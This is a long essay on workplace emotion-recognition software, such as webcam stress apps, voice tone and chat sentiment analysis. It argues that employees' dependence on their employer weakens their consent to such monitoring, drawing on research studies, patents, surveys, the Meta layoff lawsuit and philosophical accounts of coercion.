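# Emotion recognition at work and the weakness of employee consent

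## What is emotion recognition at work, and what would valid consent to it require?

Emotion recognition is software that infers a person's emotional state from signals such as the face, the voice, heart rate, typing or written text. Employers use it on call-centre agents, restaurant staff, office workers and job applicants. Academic researchers use it to study how people feel over a working day. Employers and researchers often justify using it by saying that the workers consented.

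In practice, that consent can be no more than a ticked box. For example, an office worker might get a message asking her to tick a box to join a new wellbeing app, which will use her webcam to estimate how stressed she is and show her a chart each evening. She doesn't have to take part, but her manager has told the team he hopes everyone will.

Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023) presented a very similar case to six focus groups in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* Their invented app, Amellio, collects data from a work device and a wearable sensor, and managers encourage workers to use it but don't require it. The technology already exists. The paper cites an earlier project that trained models on webcam, keyboard, calendar and email data to measure workers' stress.

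### From a face to a score

What the worker would be agreeing to depends partly on how the software turns a picture of her face into a word like "stressed". Kaur, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *I Didn’t Know I Looked Angry*, describe a comparable tool in enough detail to follow each step, though it labels emotions rather than stress.

1. A webcam on top of the monitor supplies video. The tool processes the frames on the worker's own computer as they arrive and stores no images, only the numbers that come out at the end.
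2. A neural network finds the faces in each frame, up to five of them, and the software extracts the positions of key facial features, known as landmarks.
3. A second network turns this into eight probabilities: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise, contempt and neutral. Each of the seven emotions gets a value between 0 and 1, and neutral gets whatever is left, that is, 1 minus the sum of the other seven.
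4. The researchers averaged these values over five-minute windows. The emotion with the highest average became the "dominant emotion" for that window, and they plotted the results on a chart for the worker to look at.

The last step involves more discretion than it seems to. Suppose the averages for a five-minute window are 0.70 for neutral, 0.15 for anger, 0.10 for sadness and 0.05 for everything else. The label is "neutral". But Kaur and colleagues found that neutral dominated all the other categories, so they left it out for part of their analysis. Under that rule, the label for the same five minutes would be "anger". Such a choice determines what the chart shows, but a consent form is unlikely to mention it.

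The networks learn from pictures that people have labelled. Crowd workers labelled the pictures for this tool's detector, and they could disagree, so one face might count as 75% fear and 25% anger. The detector's accuracy was about 87%. Boyd and Andalibi (2023), in *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, point out that figures like this measure how closely software agrees with human annotators, not whether either is right about what the person in the picture felt. Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, reserve "facial expression recognition" for identifying the expression on display. They use "facial affect recognition" for inferring the hidden state behind it, such as felt emotion or pain, which usually takes other signals and some context. A webcam stress app is meant to detect the hidden state, but it relies mostly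 on the displayed expression.

Voice and text tools follow the same route with different features, such as pitch and pace in place of landmarks. Language models have shortened the route for text. Benjamin Granger, a psychologist at the survey-software company Qualtrics, said in Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) that employers can now get from workplace chat to how people feel about an issue, how strongly, and what they intend. (The European Union's AI Act defines emotion recognition more narrowly, by biometric data, and so does not categorically cover text alone, as *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* (2026) notes.)

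Most of these systems rely on passive sensing, in which cameras, devices or wearables collect data without the person having to do anything. Repeated or continuous use on the same people is called affect monitoring, and this is what the worker is asked to consent to by ticking a box.

### Three uses, one tick box

Who sees the score matters at least as much as how the software produces it. In management monitoring, supervisors see results for individuals and can act on them. A wellbeing service is supposed to return the results to the worker or use them to improve her conditions. Academic researchers want data to answer a research question, and the worker may get nothing beyond a small payment. A worker might reasonably accept one of these uses and refuse the other two.

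Consent forms often blur these three purposes, because one recording can serve them all. The Chinese technology company behind *WELD* (2025), a dataset of workplace emotions, gave staff a yearly notice about a wellbeing programme. The company stated in the notice that it could use the data for internal management and for anonymised academic research.

Patent filings show that kind and harsh uses of emotion recognition can start from the same inference, that an employee feels bad. In April 2021, Biometric Update's *Microsoft and Samsung show work on health biometrics in patent filings* described a Microsoft proposal to compute an employee "anxiety score" and suggest a break. The Daily Upside (2024) described a Snap proposal in which software records tiredness, stress or anger as "work quality parameters", which the employer may consult when deciding whom to lay off.

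Granger responds by distinguishing "listening" from "monitoring". Employers who listen tell staff what they collect, report it only in aggregate and punish nobody for it, whereas monitoring is often secret and punitive. The distinction is useful, though his company sells listening tools. But it describes how the employer behaves after collecting the data, and the worker has to decide before then. She may have heard of the lawsuit that Human Resources Director reports alongside his remarks, in which 26 Meta employees allege that the company scored their productivity from keystrokes, screen content, messages and email, then used the scores to choose people for layoffs. These are allegations, and they concern productivity rather than emotion. A federal judge declined to halt the layoffs but saw "serious questions". Still, a worker deciding whether to consent has reason to consider this sort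 of reuse.

### What employers use and what companies have patented

Press reports from 2026 describe several such products. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* lists the insurer MetLife, which monitors the pitch and tone of its call-centre agents, and the furniture maker Framery, which has tested office chairs with sensors for heart rate, breathing and nervousness. Imentiv markets emotional analysis of job candidates. According to Tech Brew's *Workplace surveillance gets an emotional upgrade*, a MetLife agent who sounds tired sees a coffee cup on the screen. Tech Brew also describes MorphCast, which analyses faces in Zoom meetings, and Aware, which scans Slack messages for "sentiment and toxicity".

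Some tools grouped under emotion recognition don't recognize emotion in the strict sense. Burger King's headset chatbot, Patty, supposedly rates friendliness, but Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes it as tracking whether cashiers leave out "please" and "thank you", which software can do without inferring any feeling.

It is much harder to say how many workers these tools reach. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024) reports that over half of large US employers use them. Boyd and Andalibi, who worked at the same university, give a similar figure only as a forecast of adoption by 2024, so neither figure probably comes from an actual count.

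A survey by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, is better evidence. The OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 kinds of management software, including tools that monitor the "content or tone" of conversations, calls or emails. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a statement from TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, puts the share of firms that monitor workers' conversations and communications at 55% in the United States, 6% in the European countries surveyed and 8% in Japan. This category is an imperfect measure of emotion recognition, since it would include a firm that searches email for leaked documents but not one that points webcams at faces. Still, many American firms seem to already collect the voice and text data that emotion recognition could use.

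Patent applications reveal more about what developers hope to sell. Boyd and Andalibi searched US filings in December 2020, found 879 on automated emotion recognition, and closely read the 86 whose applicants mentioned use on workers or job candidates. Text and speech were the most common inputs, each appearing in a little under half of these filings, while facial images appeared in under a third. Some applicants listed a very wide range of inputs, including family information, medical data and purchase history. Almost half of the filings did not describe their training data at all.

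The proposed actions matter most for consent. In 36 filings the system would produce a report or visualisation, and in 24 it would make recommendations to the monitored person. But 23 described actions that could directly affect someone's employment, mostly performance evaluation. Many applicants also claimed their systems could uncover feelings that people were deliberately hiding, and only one asked the monitored people to label their own data.

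Applicants write patents broadly to keep competitors out, so none of this shows what employers actually do. Interest has continued since 2020. The Irish Times column *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) mentions filings by Microsoft on expressions and body language in meetings, by Amazon on emotion in the voice and by Nvidia on emotion in audio, but notes that most patents never become products. 404 Media's *Meta Patents AI Device That Tracks Your Emotions* reports the newest example, a December 2025 filing for a non-workplace wearable that would record its owner all day, infer a mood and adjust workouts to suit.

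### The conditions of valid consent

Valid consent to research or monitoring usually has five conditions. The person must have the capacity to understand the proposal and decide on it. She needs information about what the employer or researcher will collect, what they will infer from it, who will see the result and what might follow. Her agreement must be voluntary, meaning she could refuse without a penalty or a reasonable fear of one. It must also be specific, so agreeing to a private stress chart does not count as agreeing to a manager's dashboard. Finally, she must be able to withdraw her consent later.

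Working adults usually have the capacity to consent, but the other four conditions all cause problems. Chowdhary and colleagues examine them using the FRIES test, which requires consent to be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific. The test comes from Planned Parenthood, the American sexual-health organisation, and draws on the feminist argument that consent to sex requires a positive sign that the person wants it ("yes means yes"). Under the older rule of "no means no", silence or reluctant compliance could pass for agreement, even when one person had good reason to be afraid of refusing. Chowdhary and colleagues applied the test to workplaces because it accounts for unequal power, and because sensing technologies, like sex, involve the body.

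Four of the letters match conditions on the older list. The new condition, "enthusiastic," is demanding. People agree to many things at work without enthusiasm, such as fire drills, and nobody concludes that their consent was void. Enthusiasm probably works better as a warning sign than as a requirement. If hardly anyone in an office is keen on a wellbeing app but nearly everyone has signed up, they probably did so for reasons other than the app's merits.

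Passive sensing makes several of these conditions harder to meet, even before considering the employer's power over the worker. A worker agrees once, and the camera then runs unnoticed for months. She often cannot refuse the data collection and keep the service, because the service consists of the data. The software can also record other people. In the study by Kaur and colleagues, 4 of the 15 participants had shared or open offices, and the tool picked up additional faces. The researchers rightly excluded that data, but an employer running the same software might not.

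### How much can a worker know about her own score?

A more basic problem with the information condition is that the people writing the consent form may not know what the score measures. To test this, Kaur and colleagues had fifteen employees of a large technology company work for one day with the tool running and write down how they felt roughly every half hour. This produced 215 moments with both a diary entry and a software reading, and the researchers classified both as positive, negative or neutral.

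The dominant emotion matched the diary 35.4% of the time, while random guessing among the three possible answers would match about a third of the time. The researchers raised the match to 58.6%, but only by counting unusual spikes in emotion and adding a rule that a negative or neutral face counts as positive when the worker is typing hard and leaning in. They drew that rule partly from interviews with the same 15 people, so the higher figure probably overstates the method's accuracy. The method also classified one participant's yawns as surprise and another participant, who is short and looks up at her screen, as angry.

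The study was small, covered a single day and used a tool that is now several years old. Diaries are also an imperfect standard, since people misjudge and misreport their moods. The most awkward finding for consent is that when participants looked over their charts the next day, they judged 85% of the same 215 points accurate. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because participants had expected very little of the tool and were rating its record of their activity along with its reading of their faces. Even so, letting workers try a system before they agree to it may leave them more confident in it than they should be.

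Newer models have not removed the underlying difficulty. Georgiou and colleagues reviewed 167 studies, most from 2023 or later, and still list overlapping expressions (such as fear and surprise), disagreement among annotators, and variation across cultures, ages and genders as open problems. Better training on labelled faces cannot establish what an expression means. The Decoder cites the neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett for the finding that Americans scowl only about 35% of the times they are angry. Errors may also affect some groups more than others. The Atlantic's *The Rise of Emotional Surveillance* describes a 2018 study by Lauren Rhue in which emotion-recognition software rated Black basketball players angrier than their white teammates, sometimes even when they were smiling.

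Developers can be more candid about uncertainty. The text-based system in *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation* can decline to make a prediction and has a statistical limit on its average loss. However, the limit does not apply to the predictions it does make, which are the ones a worker would care about. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (2026) proposes that whoever deploys an emotion recognition device should disclose which emotion it attributed and with what confidence, and let the person correct or reject the label. One of Kaur's participants wanted much the same for interpretations of their yawns.

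Suppose all of this works, and the worker with the tick box receives a short, honest form that gives the error rates for people like her, the name of everyone who will see her chart, and the date on which the company will delete it. She understands every line. Her manager still hopes that everyone will join, and her employer still controls her pay, tasks, promotion and whether she keeps her job, while she has no comparable power over her employer. Is her consent voluntary, even with perfect information?

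## Why does depending on an employer weaken consent?

Whether an employee ticks the consent box depends mostly on what she thinks will happen if she doesn't. Nobody has threatened her, but the manager who hopes everyone will join also writes her appraisal, and she may wonder whether he will remember who didn't. *Research involving employees* (2025), Northeastern University's guidance for academics who recruit their own colleagues and subordinates, says an employee may think that taking part will improve her next evaluation or that it could affect her request for a flexible schedule.

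### The cost of refusing

Even a small fear of losing her job can make a worker sign a consent form, so her signature doesn't show whether she would agree to monitoring if she were free to refuse. Suppose she would want at least $500 from a stranger to give up the privacy she would lose to a monitoring app. Her job pays $60,000 a year, and she thinks there is a 2% chance that refusing would eventually cost her the job. Her expected loss from refusing is 0.02 × $60,000, or $1,200. She signs because losing $500 worth of privacy leaves her $700 better off than refusing.

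Her employer now has a signed form, but it shows only that she values her privacy at less than $1,200. A colleague who would happily have joined for nothing signs the same form, and nobody can tell the two apart. She would sign even if she put the risk of dismissal below 2%, as long as it was above $500 ÷ $60,000, which is about 0.8%, or one in 120. A 10% chance of missing a $6,000 raise would also be enough to make her sign.

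These rough figures treat losing the job as losing exactly one year's pay. If she could find an equally good job within three months, she would lose only $15,000, so the 2% risk would cost her $300 on average and she would refuse. If she is the main earner in a town with one large employer, she could lose far more than $60,000. A signature on the same form from the same manager can therefore be meaningful for one worker and nearly meaningless for another, depending on how much each would lose with the job.

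### What a refusal tells a manager

Refusing emotion recognition may also change what people think of an employee. Higgins (2013), in training slides on employees as research participants, says colleagues may see those who decline as outsiders, as uncooperative, or as not committed to the department's success. A manager can reach a similar view through sound reasoning as well as through prejudice.

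In a second invented example, a manager has 100 staff and thinks 20 of them plan to leave. He expects 40% of the leavers to refuse emotion monitoring, because they have something to hide, but only 10% of the stayers. That makes 8 refusals from the 20 leavers and 8 from the 80 stayers. Half of the 16 people who refuse are leavers, so when he learns that someone refused, he should raise his estimate that she is leaving from 20% to 50%. The same estimate applies to the eight stayers who refused, though they may simply dislike webcams. For someone who signs, his estimate falls to 12 in 84, or about 14%.

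The pressure to sign grows if the stayers realize that refusing makes them look likely to leave. Suppose four of the eight stayers who refused now sign to avoid suspicion. Leavers then account for 8 of the 12 remaining refusals, so a worker who refuses has a 67% chance of being a leaver. Each stayer who gives in makes refusing look more suspicious for those who still hold out. A very high sign-up rate might therefore be a symptom of pressure.

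The same arithmetic applies to distress. A worker who is struggling has more reason than most to avoid a stress detector, so her manager may read a refusal as a sign that she is struggling. These inferences depend on the assumed rates. If leavers and stayers refused equally often, the manager would learn nothing from a refusal. He also can't draw conclusions about individuals if he never learns who refused.

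### When the boss asks

It also matters who makes the request. In *Vulnerability in Research Subjects* (2001), the philosopher Kenneth Kipnis distinguishes two kinds of vulnerability that usually occur together when a boss asks. "Juridic" vulnerability means being subject to the authority of people who may have their own interest in your taking part. It comes from the organisation's formal structure, so it remains however friendly the boss is. "Deferential" vulnerability is a tendency to go along with other people while privately unwilling. It can occur without formal authority, as when people find it hard to turn down a popular charity appeal in front of colleagues. Kean University's *Research in the Workplace* warns that employees are likely to see their employers as authority figures to whom they owe deference.

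The distinction between deference and juridic vulnerability affects which remedies might work. Northeastern University suggests that someone outside the supervisory relationship should do the recruiting, and Kipnis cites a US advisory committee that wanted officers kept out of the room when researchers recruited enlisted soldiers. These measures probably reduce deference, but they do less about juridic vulnerability because the manager still decides on promotions. The University of Virginia's review board is stricter and generally does not allow researchers to study their own employees.

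A boss's request does not always lead to a bad decision, though. *Voluntariness of Consent to Research* (Appelbaum, Lidz and Klitzman, 2009) describes a 36-year-old man who joined a treatment study for substance abuse after his boss suggested it. He rated the pressure five out of ten for both importance and unfairness. But he said that he needed the help, that only half of his motive was to please his boss, and that he was extremely pleased to be in the study. It is unclear whether his consent was voluntary, and even less clear that he would have been better off if nobody had asked him.

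### Company devices and company data

Consent is also weaker because employers usually own the laptop, the headset and the messaging account. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) notes that an Illinois law protects workers from retaliation if they refuse access to their personal accounts, but leaves employers free to monitor the use of company equipment. A worker who turns down a wellbeing app may therefore protect little of her privacy, because her employer can often still collect her keystrokes and messages through the same laptop. She may reasonably decide that refusing isn't worth the trouble.

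The employer can also change how it uses the data later. Gelman and colleagues describe monitoring software at Barclays that first showed the bank's leadership anonymised data on how long staff worked at their desks. The bank later extended it to track individuals. An employee's consent to the anonymised version would not have covered individual tracking.

### The Meta lawsuit

Several of these pressures appear together in the lawsuit that the 26 Meta employees filed in July 2026 over monitoring data and layoffs, not emotion recognition. Sellers (2026) reports in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* that they allege Meta also drew on AI agents trained on employees' messages and documents, and on dashboards of how much AI each person used. They say that their scores fell while they were on protected leave, and that this counted against them in a round of about 8,000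 job cuts.

Meta denies this. One of its HR directors declared that human leaders made the selections, using criteria such as job level, past ratings and tenure, and that AI made none of the decisions. Judge William Orrick found that the plaintiffs had raised serious questions but had not shown that they were likely to win.

Even if the allegations are false, they can affect a worker's decision about a wellbeing app if she finds them plausible enough to raise her estimate of the risk of losing her job if she refuses. In the first example, a worker who puts that risk at 0.5% faces an expected loss of $300 and refuses. If news of the lawsuit raises her estimate to 2%, she signs.

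She would also struggle to find out whether her fear was justified. Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit* (2026) quotes Orrick as saying of the plaintiffs that "they were not in the rooms where it happened", and cites legal experts who said that workers often have little idea how their employers use AI. Ortutay and Olson (2026), in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, do report one allegation that comes close to an open threat. One plaintiff claims that a manager warned him he would be selected for the layoffs if he took medical leave.

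Some workers depend on their employer for their legal status as well as their pay. Four of the plaintiffs hold work visas that Meta sponsors. After their jobs end, they may have only 60 days to find a new sponsor before they risk losing that status (Chowdhury, 2026, *Meta layoffs put four employees on visa at risk of leaving US*), and they cannot work in the meantime. Orrick called this danger "more than speculation" and ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected the four.

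He treated lost health coverage differently. He thought an arbitrator could make up for it later with damages or back pay, so it did not justify an emergency order. That may be a sensible rule for courts, but it poorly describes how a worker thinks about refusing her manager. Someone halfway through cancer treatment cannot pay for this month's care with compensation that arrives next year. In the first example, depending on the employer for a visa or insurance raises the $60,000 but does not change the 2%. If a worker considers losing her job and her right to stay in the country a $300,000 loss, a risk of one in 600 is enough to make her sign.

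### The habit of signing

Employees also sign many agreements without weighing them, and few think they could decline an arbitration agreement. Reuters reports that such agreements bind a majority of US workers. The Meta plaintiffs are among them, so they cannot bring a class action or take their case to a jury.

Kipnis distinguishes consent to a contract, which creates obligations, from consent to research, which only gives permission. If you agree to mow my lawn for money, we each owe the other something, but a person who agrees to take part in research does not take on a duty by agreeing. Workplaces rely largely on contractual consent, so when HR sends a research form through the same system as the expenses policy, an employee may well take it for one more rule of the job.

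### Coercion, undue influence or exploitation?

Most of this is not coercion in the narrower sense that philosophers use, although people often call all of it that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the conditions that Robert Nozick proposed in 1969. Somewhat simplified, one person coerces another if he wants to stop her from doing something, tells her that he will make her worse off if she does it, and she believes him and holds back partly for that reason. By this test, a manager who says "anyone who opts out can forget about promotion" coerces a worker who signs because she believes him. Saying "I hope everyone will join" is not coercion, because the manager has announced no consequence for refusing.

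Most philosophers who followed Nozick hold that threats coerce and offers don't. They agree that a threat would leave the person worse off than some baseline, but disagree about which baseline to use. In Nozick's own example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer if the baseline is what the slave expects, because it improves on that, but a threat if the baseline is how anyone ought to treat him.

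A workplace version is less brutal but has the same structure. Suppose an employer that already reads everyone's chat messages promises to stop doing so for anyone who wears a stress-sensing wristband. This is a generous offer compared with what the staff are used to, but a threat if they have a right to private messages. Employers largely decide what their staff are used to, which is a good reason to prefer the moral baseline, as the philosopher Alan Wertheimer does. He considers a proposal coercive if refusing it would leave the person worse off than she ought to be and she has no reasonable choice except to give in.

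Most simple payments pass Wertheimer's test. *Payment in challenge studies* applies it to people who volunteer for medical research, and argues that an offer of money leaves them better off in one way while they remain free to decline. An employee's freedom to decline is doubtful, and it may have been missing before anyone offered money.

The Belmont Report, a founding document of American research ethics, defines coercion as an overt threat of harm that one person intentionally makes to another to get compliance, as *Compensation of subjects for participation in biomedical research in resource-limited settings* notes. University guidance is often looser. Northeastern University, for example, tells its researchers that coercion need not be intentional. *The shell game* objects to such stretching and mentions a review board that called the word "hope" coercive in a brochure about clinical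 trials. The objection has some merit. If critics accuse an employer of coercion, it can clear itself by showing that nobody made a threat, without addressing how dependence weakens consent.

"Undue influence" comes closer, although writers on research ethics mostly use it for excessive offers. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (2026) lists three worries about large payments: they might distort how people see the risks, lead people to conceal facts that would exclude them, or be impossible to resist. None of these worries applies to a worker who gets nothing for joining.

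Appelbaum and colleagues give a broader account that includes pressure within a relationship. They hold that an influence makes a decision involuntary only if it is external, intentional, illegitimate, and the cause of the decision. When the manager says he hopes everyone will join, the influence is external, and he presumably means it to have an effect. Whether it is legitimate is debatable. Managers may urge staff to attend a training course, but they have much less justification for urging them to hand over readings of their moods. Causation varies from person to person because some of the team would have joined anyway, so the same remark could invalidate one employee's consent but not another's.

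This account is little help when nobody says anything. Appelbaum and colleagues accept that workplace culture can profoundly influence a choice, but because nobody intends that influence, they hold that the consent is normally valid. Otherwise, they point out, no poor person and no employee of a teaching hospital could agree to take part in research. They regard a feeling of pressure that nobody has applied as a misperception, which researchers should correct. But the worker in the first example may not have misperceived anything, since her 2% could be exactly right. Their model comes from the law of informed consent, and a court has good reason to look for someone who did wrong, but an employer or researcher who wants to know whether a signature shows willingness doesn't need to find a wrongdoer.

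Exploitation is a different complaint, which *Exploitation, Criminalization, and Pecuniary Trade in the Organs of Living People* defines as taking unjust advantage of someone. It does not have to involve a threat, so the definition fits an employer that benefits from a fear it never meant to create. An outside researcher would have to pay the worker in the first example $500 for her data, while her employer gets the same data for nothing because she is worried about her job. Paying her $500 might address the exploitation, but no one could tell from her signature whether the money or the fear had persuaded her.

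Kipnis's terms seem to me the most exact available, or at any rate the least accusatory, for cases where nobody threatens the employee, pressures them or profits unfairly.

For Kipnis, consent is a power to make permissible what would otherwise be wrong. If I say you may take my lawnmower, you may take it. But consent can fail, as when I say you may take my neighbour's. Being under someone's authority can also make consent fail, even if everyone behaves well. Kipnis holds that researchers who find such a vulnerability must inquire further and add safeguards where necessary, but need not stop the research.

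### Why emotional data raises the stakes

Workers have more to lose from emotional data than from data on typing speed, though most of this applies to both. Granger, the Qualtrics psychologist, told Human Resources Director that surveys capture what people consciously report, while their behaviour reveals much more. He said that employers who want to predict who will perform well or leave should combine survey answers, behavioural data and written comments. Even if the software is too inaccurate for this, the worker has to consider that the employer may believe its results.

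This removes a safe option that the second example left open. If the study measured typing speed, a worker who was planning to leave could join and appear loyal without revealing her plans. If it measures emotion, workers with the most to hide have no safe choice, because refusing attracts suspicion and joining may expose them.

The readings could also interest the security department. Gelman and colleagues list resentment toward the organisation as a characteristic of employees who deliberately steal data or do damage, and recommend tuning detection tools to psychological and behavioural indicators. A worker who agreed to a stress chart is unlikely to have expected it to be used for this kind of detection.

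Health is probably the most sensitive inference. Several weeks of tired or low readings might suggest depression, a pregnancy or the side effects of a medicine, none of which the worker has mentioned. Some employers do collect such information. Gelman and colleagues report that H&M kept details of its Nuremberg employees' health, time off and family problems until an accident exposed the files and a German regulator fined the company. Emotion recognition could let an employer guess at similar facts without asking. A wrong guess may do as much damage as a right one, since the manager cannot tell which guesses are right.

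Workers also have limited control over what they reveal. An unhappy employee can tick "fine" on a survey or skip the question, but she can't slow her pulse at will. She may manage her face and voice for an hour, but doing so all day is tiring work. People who consent to share information usually know roughly what they will be sharing, whereas an employee who agrees to emotion recognition learns what she revealed only afterward, if at all.

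### Is it paternalistic to discount this consent?

A serious objection is that employees accept wages, night shifts and dangerous work from the same employers, under the same power imbalance, and most people treat those agreements as real choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes firing workers who shirk as ordinary, non-coercive commerce. It seems condescending to say that an adult who can agree to repair roofs for a living cannot agree to a webcam.

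Research ethicists have made similar points. *Employees as Research Participants* describes employees as vulnerable subjects, but warns that a blanket ban on studying them could harm their welfare and freedom. *Compensation for cures*, on paid medical volunteers, doubts that experts are better equipped than the volunteers to decide whether an offer has clouded the volunteers' judgment. Kipnis recalls that prisoners with HIV rightly complained when protective rules kept them out of the early drug trials that were their only hope of benefit.

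One reply is that societies do not leave wages, hours and hazards to individual consent. Minimum-wage laws and safety rules generally apply even to workers who would waive them. The comparison with other working conditions therefore supports some minimum protection against emotion monitoring, but not a ban, because workers may still agree to a great deal once the minimum is met, including risky jobs such as roofing.

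A stronger reply uses Kipnis's distinction between contracts and permission. Wages and hours are openly terms of a bargain. A wellbeing app or a research study, however, is presented as voluntary, and an employer or researcher who relies on that claim to justify the app or study should be able to support it. This reply works against researchers and providers of "optional" apps, but not against an employer that openly makes monitoring a condition of the job. It might even tempt some employers to impose monitoring this way.

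Defenders of workers' privacy might add that hours and hazards are often inseparable from the work, whereas feelings are not. This is convincing for an accountant with a webcam on her monitor, but less so for a call-centre agent, because customers can hear her tone of voice and her employer has an ordinary interest in it.

The charge of paternalism also rests on the assumption that signing affects only the person who signs. In the second example, every loyal worker who signs makes the remaining refusals look more suspicious. A rule limiting what managers may ask for would protect workers from the effects of one another's signatures, much as a limit on working hours protects people who don't want to prove their commitment by staying late. This aim is different from protecting a worker against her own bad judgment. How much weight it deserves depends on whether managers really do find refusals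 more suspicious as more workers sign, which is an assumption of the example.

Finally, giving less weight to a worker's signature does not have to stop anyone from joining. A worker who wants a stress chart can still have one, but her employer must justify the monitoring by more than her signature. *Employees as Research Participants* takes roughly this position, recommending that employees be allowed to take part, with restrictions, and that their decision have no effect on promotion or evaluation. *Ethical Considerations for Enrolling “Invested Parties” in Large-Scale Clinical Studies* suggests giving junior staff an independent support person who can assess whether they are joining freely. The objection still fully applies to an outright ban, which would take the chart away from someone who wanted it. Anyone who favours a ban needs a further argument, for example that the software is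 too inaccurate or the likely harm too great.

Defenders of workplace consent can also point out that people under someone else's authority sometimes report little pressure. Appelbaum and colleagues cite a study of thirty prisoners who had taken part in questionnaire research. Only one reported threats or force, and all thirty felt that they had made the final decision themselves. But there are few studies in this area, their methods differ, and someone who is afraid to refuse may also be afraid to admit it. Prisoners answering a questionnaire are also in a very different situation from office workers in front of a webcam, so it would be better to ask employees about emotion monitoring itself.

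## What do workers say when asked to accept emotion monitoring?

Workers asked about emotion monitoring in focus groups, interviews and surveys have mostly responded unfavourably. Many doubt that they could refuse, and some expect to miss a promotion or lose their job because of a bad reading. But some people with mental health conditions hope it will help them, and staff at a Finnish institute who work with the technology are fairly positive about it.

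### Fifteen people consider a wellbeing app

Chowdhary and colleagues come closest to asking about consent itself. In August 2022 they recruited 15 people from 10 organisations in the United States, Britain, Canada and India, including software developers, designers, researchers and someone who had organised for a union. They met online in six focus groups of about 90 minutes, though one group had only one participant after a late rescheduling. The team showed participants the consent screen for Amellio, the invented app that managers encourage but don't require, and discussed with them what would stop a worker from meaningfully agreeing to it. The team sorted these obstacles into four layers.

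| Layer | What participants described |
|---|---|
| The employer's power | Employers own the devices and the data, put profit first, and control pay and, in the United States, often health insurance |
| Consequences of that power | Workers don't know their rights or how the employer will use the data, can't really negotiate, have little recourse, and may feel that they have to agree |
| Risks of the technology | The data are sensitive, and the inferences may be wrong, biased or useless |
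| Technical barriers | Workers can't see how the app works, it rarely asks again after the first agreement, and refusing one part means losing all of it |

Some of these worries would remain even if the app were well built. One participant pointed out that even if Amellio encrypted every reading, the employer might still see that someone had opened the app on a work computer. The participant with union experience said that many workers wrongly think HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, protects them from their employer.

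The participants disagreed about when a request becomes coercive. Several thought workers might agree just to avoid disappointing or disobeying a manager. One software developer objected only to singling people out, and saw no problem as long as the company sent everybody the same invitation. A general invitation would feel less personal, but it can still leave the company with a list of everyone who declined.

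### A better form, a meeting or a law

The researchers then showed the groups three possible improvements. One was a redesigned consent screen that explained more, let people choose which data to share and allowed them to ask questions. Participants preferred it to the original, and especially liked being able to choose and ask questions. But one felt that she was still expected to say yes, and noticed that the tick boxes came before any explanation of how the data would be analysed. Another complained that there was no clear way to say no. People who build emotion-monitoring systems also doubted that letting workers choose which data to share was technically realistic, since a model trained on several kinds of data may not work properly without one of them.

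The second idea was a conversation in which the worker could question her manager and one of Amellio's developers. A few participants liked this because users rarely meet the people who build their software. Others thought that attending would mark a worker as someone with concerns, and that people who did not intend to use the app would stay away. One participant worried that the app would reveal their autism, a concern they would not raise with a manager. This is a serious flaw in the proposal, because a meeting meant to relieve the pressure on reluctant workers would help the manager identify them.

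Participants were also divided about a legal rule on how companies handle employees' health data. One favoured it because employers dislike being sued, but also rejected the idea of an employer knowing anything about their health, even with their consent. The participant with union experience expected companies to lie about complying, and described the American labour board as slow and its penalties as trivial for a large company.

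The participants were not typical workers. All were white or Asian, highly educated, and had expertise in software, privacy or AI. They probably noticed technical problems that others would miss, but they may have underestimated the pressure to sign, because a software developer can usually find another job more easily than a call-centre agent can. The researchers also deliberately kept the description of Amellio vague, so participants could have imagined an app that was worse or better than one a real employer would introduce.

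### What people expect employers to do with the readings

*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) analyses written answers from a larger sample of 395 American adults. Of these, 289 came from a sample balanced to match the US population by age, sex and race. The other 106 came from an extra sample of people of colour, transgender and non-binary people, and people with experience of mental illness. Respondents first rated how comfortable they would be with 28 workplace uses of emotion recognition, then described in their own words any benefits and risks they saw.

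| What respondents wrote | Share of the 395 |
|---|---|
| They would lose privacy | 50.9% |
| The software would get them wrong and the employer would believe it | 36% |
| Employers would make unjust decisions, such as firing people or denying promotions | 33.4% |
| They saw no benefit to themselves | 32% |
| Employers could notice who needs support and provide it | 30.6% |
| They would change their behaviour or feelings to suit the software | 7.6% |
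| They would refuse, quit or turn down the job | 3.5% |

The last figure amounts to about 14 people, who brought up refusal themselves. The researchers never asked everyone whether they would refuse, so the figure doesn't show that the other 96.5% would accept. The 14 also meant different things. One, who was retired, said she would never take a job with such an employer, another would start looking for a new job, and a third would never agree to the monitoring. Of these three, only the last was talking about withholding consent while keeping the job, which is what a voluntary scheme supposedly allows.

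One full-time employee called consent "largely illusory" because employers already have so much control that little would restrain how they used the information. This is one person's opinion, and the researchers did not report how many others shared it.

The scenarios probably made respondents more favourable to emotion monitoring, because they mentioned purposes such as diagnosing illness early or preventing self-harm but no risks. Even so, a third of respondents saw no benefit to themselves. The percentages aren't national estimates, because of the extra sample and because everyone came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

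Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on use of face recognition in the workplace*, published in April 2023, found that 70% of American adults opposed employers using face recognition to analyse workers' expressions, while 9% were in favour. A smaller majority, 52% to 25%, opposed using it to track how often people take breaks. Many people who object to expression analysis therefore don't object to all automated monitoring. About two-thirds of adults also thought that employers using AI would misuse the information they collected about workers' performance.

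Pew asked what employers should do, not whether respondents would consent if asked. Someone can oppose the practice in general and still consent when her own manager asks.

### Workers already under emotion recognition

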